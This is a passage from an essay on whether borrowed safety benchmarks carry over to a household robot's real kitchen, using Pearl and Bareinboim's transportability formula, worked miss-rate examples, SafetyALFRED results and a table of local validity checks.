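Even if a score means the same thing for the robot, the robot will meet different hazards. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study a similar problem under the name transportability. In their example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can take the results for each age group and average them again using New York's ages. In simplified form,

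P*(y) = Σ P(y|z) P*(z)

where y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the star marks the new setting. The full version has do(x) in the first two terms, to show that the experimenters assigned the treatment instead of observing who chose it.

For the robot, let y be a missed hazard and z the way the hazard appears. Suppose the model misses 2% of hazards stated in words and 20% of those it can only see. If 90% of the test's hazards are in words but only 30% of the kitchen's are, then

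missed in the test = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

missed in the kitchen = 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%

The model is no worse at either kind of hazard, yet it misses almost four times as many.

The formula works only if each kind of hazard has the same miss rate in the test as in the kitchen, and if using the robot doesn't change which kinds it meets. The test must also have included every kind. If it had no visual hazards, there would be no 20% to reweight. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimates how a model will perform after deployment, and likewise depends on enough overlap between the old and new cases.

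Pearl and Bareinboim show these assumptions in a diagram, drawing an arrow from each suspected difference between the settings to whatever it affects. An arrow to the mix of hazards is harmless, because the formula corrects for it. An arrow directly to the misses blocks the correction, unless some further measurement accounts for the difference. Leaving out an arrow is a claim that the settings don't differ in that way. Someone has to defend that claim from knowledge of the settings, because the same data can fit two causal explanations that require different formulas.

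Choosing the wrong z can also make the calculation wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine grouping people by language skill when age is what really affects the treatment. If New Yorkers learn the language at a different age, people with equal skill in the two cities will differ in age. "Visible only" could mislead the company in the same way. Suppose the model misses 10% of hazards in clear view and 60% of those partly hidden, and 80% of the test pictures show the hazard clearly, which gives the 20% average. If only half the visual hazards in a real kitchen are in clear view, their average miss rate rises to 35%, and the overall miss rate is 25.1% instead of 14.6%. Splitting the visual hazards into clear and partly hidden ones would correct the formula.

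### When acting changes the miss rates

A robot's movements affect what it sees next, whereas a chat model receives the same test questions whatever it answers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a related point about open-ended conversations, where later inputs can depend on the model's replies, so evaluators have to justify any assumptions about those inputs. In a kitchen inspection described in *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a model had parts of the stove and floor in view but stopped before moving closer and reported no hazards. Moving closer would have given it a clear view of the partly hidden hazards.

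If the robot's behaviour changes only the mix of hazards, the company can still use the formula, as long as it measures the mix while this robot is working. Pearl and Bareinboim then replace P*(z) with P*(z|do(x)). If 90% of the hazards the working robot meets are visible only, it misses 18.2% of all the hazards it meets.

The formula fails if acting changes the miss rates themselves. Suppose the model has to plan its next movement while it watches for danger, and now misses 10% of stated hazards and 50% of visible ones. With the 30/70 mix, the true figure is

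0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%

while the formula still gives 14.6%. A more exact count of the hazards in the kitchen would not help, because the 2% and 20% no longer apply.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports measured results for a similar move. Its simulated kitchens contain six kinds of hazard, such as a phone in a sink. In one test, a model had to detect whether a scene contained a hazard. In the other, it had to remove any hazard before carrying out a household task. The results below are averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

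| | Images and a text description | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the hazard when asked | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| Removed the hazard during a task | 60.1% | 33.1% |

With the 30/70 mix, the recognition results imply that the model would miss 35.5% of hazards, but it would actually leave 58.8% in place. Part of that gap comes from measuring removal instead of recognition, since removing a hazard takes more than noticing it, but a kitchen's owner cares whether hazards are removed.

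The company couldn't fix this by subtracting a standard amount from every recognition score. From images alone, Gemini recognised every fire hazard but removed only 29.4% of them, while it recognised half of the food-spoilage hazards and removed them all. These figures are rough, because Torres-Fonseca and colleagues ran Gemini on only 100 examples to save money. They also gave each model the correct action history at every step, so its mistakes could not lead it into a different situation, and they regard their results as a best case.

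### Local evidence for each premise

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires a safety test to have enough cases to detect differences that matter, inputs that represent real use, and results that hold beyond the test items. The company has to establish much of this in the new setting when it borrows a test. The table gives a check for each premise in the kitchen.

| Premise | Local check | Warning sign |
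|---|---|---|
| The score depends on the hazard | Matched pairs: the same scene with the phone in the sink or on a shelf | The robot treats both alike |
| A bad system gets a bad score | Run a system known to be bad, such as one with its camera covered | It scores nearly as well as the real robot |
| The grader rewards safe work | Run a robot that does nothing and one that always raises the alarm | Either one scores well |
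| Results hold in new kitchens | Split by deployment site, so that whole kitchens stay out of training and tuning | The score falls sharply in those kitchens |
| Information about a hazard leads to action | Change that information and score what the robot does | Its answers change but its movements don't |

The tests by Torres-Fonseca and colleagues would expose both of the simple robots in the table. The 163 runs without added hazards would catch a robot that always raises the alarm, and the requirement that models remove hazards would catch one that does nothing.

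*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adjusts a cheap automatic judge to agree with more trusted ratings, then tests whether the adjustment still works on other systems. The adjustment failed on a deliberately unhelpful system, so the method doesn't report absolute scores for that system. If the company wants an automatic judge to grade videos of its robot, it should include some videos of a reckless robot, because a judge adjusted only on videos of careful robots may score a reckless one too highly.

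Extra scenes from the same kitchen add little evidence, just as repeated recordings of one speaker do, so the company should film in as many kitchens as it can.

The last check would catch a robot that has the right information but ignores it, as some policies did when asked for a different object. An evaluator could change the description from "the stove is off" to "the stove is on", keep everything else fixed, and see whether the robot tries to turn the knob.

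### Cost, and the case for an imperfect test

Some of these checks take little work, which matters because a company may have borrowed the test to avoid work. Running a robot that does nothing takes almost no effort. If the company has good reason to think that the miss rates carry over, it needs to measure only the mix of hazards, which it can count from ordinary kitchen video without running the robot. Pearl and Bareinboim see this as a main benefit of their formulas, which identify the measurements a study needs and those it can leave out.

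Finding a large failure also takes far fewer trials than the hundreds needed to show that a rate is below 1%. Suppose the company tests the robot on 50 independent hazards. It should expect about 7 misses if the formula's 14.6% is right and about 19 if the true rate is 38%. If the company rejects the formula at 13 or more misses, it would reject a correct formula about 2% of the time and detect a true rate of 38% about 97% of the time.

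Statistics can replace new data only up to a point. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses ratings from AI personas to help correct for differences between a test and real use, but the corrections still need information about the real setting. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, considers an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on test cases that may have been in the model's training data. He proves that the evaluator can estimate the model's performance accurately only if a small number of cases make up nearly all of real use. A transit company's chatbot may come close to meeting this condition, since so many passengers ask the price of a monthly pass. A kitchen may also have a few common hazards, but the rare ones could do the most damage.

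Another objection, that an imperfect test is better than none, is often right for choosing between models. Rankings tend to hold even when the exact scores don't, though they held poorly when researchers moved the robots' cameras. The objection is less convincing for deciding whether a robot is safe enough to use. If the company will let the robot work alone when it misses no more than 5% of hazards, the robot passes on the borrowed score of 3.8% but fails on the reweighted score of 14.6%. With no score, the company might have kept a person in the kitchen, in which case the imperfect test would have made things worse.

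A bad borrowed score is not conclusive either, as Gemini's results on spoiled food show, but it is a sensible reason to look at another model first. The company can save money by using the old test to pick two or three candidates and running the local checks only on those. The company should also write down which premises it has not checked. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. That criticism is useful to the company, since someone who knows kitchens may see at once that the miss rates won't carry over.
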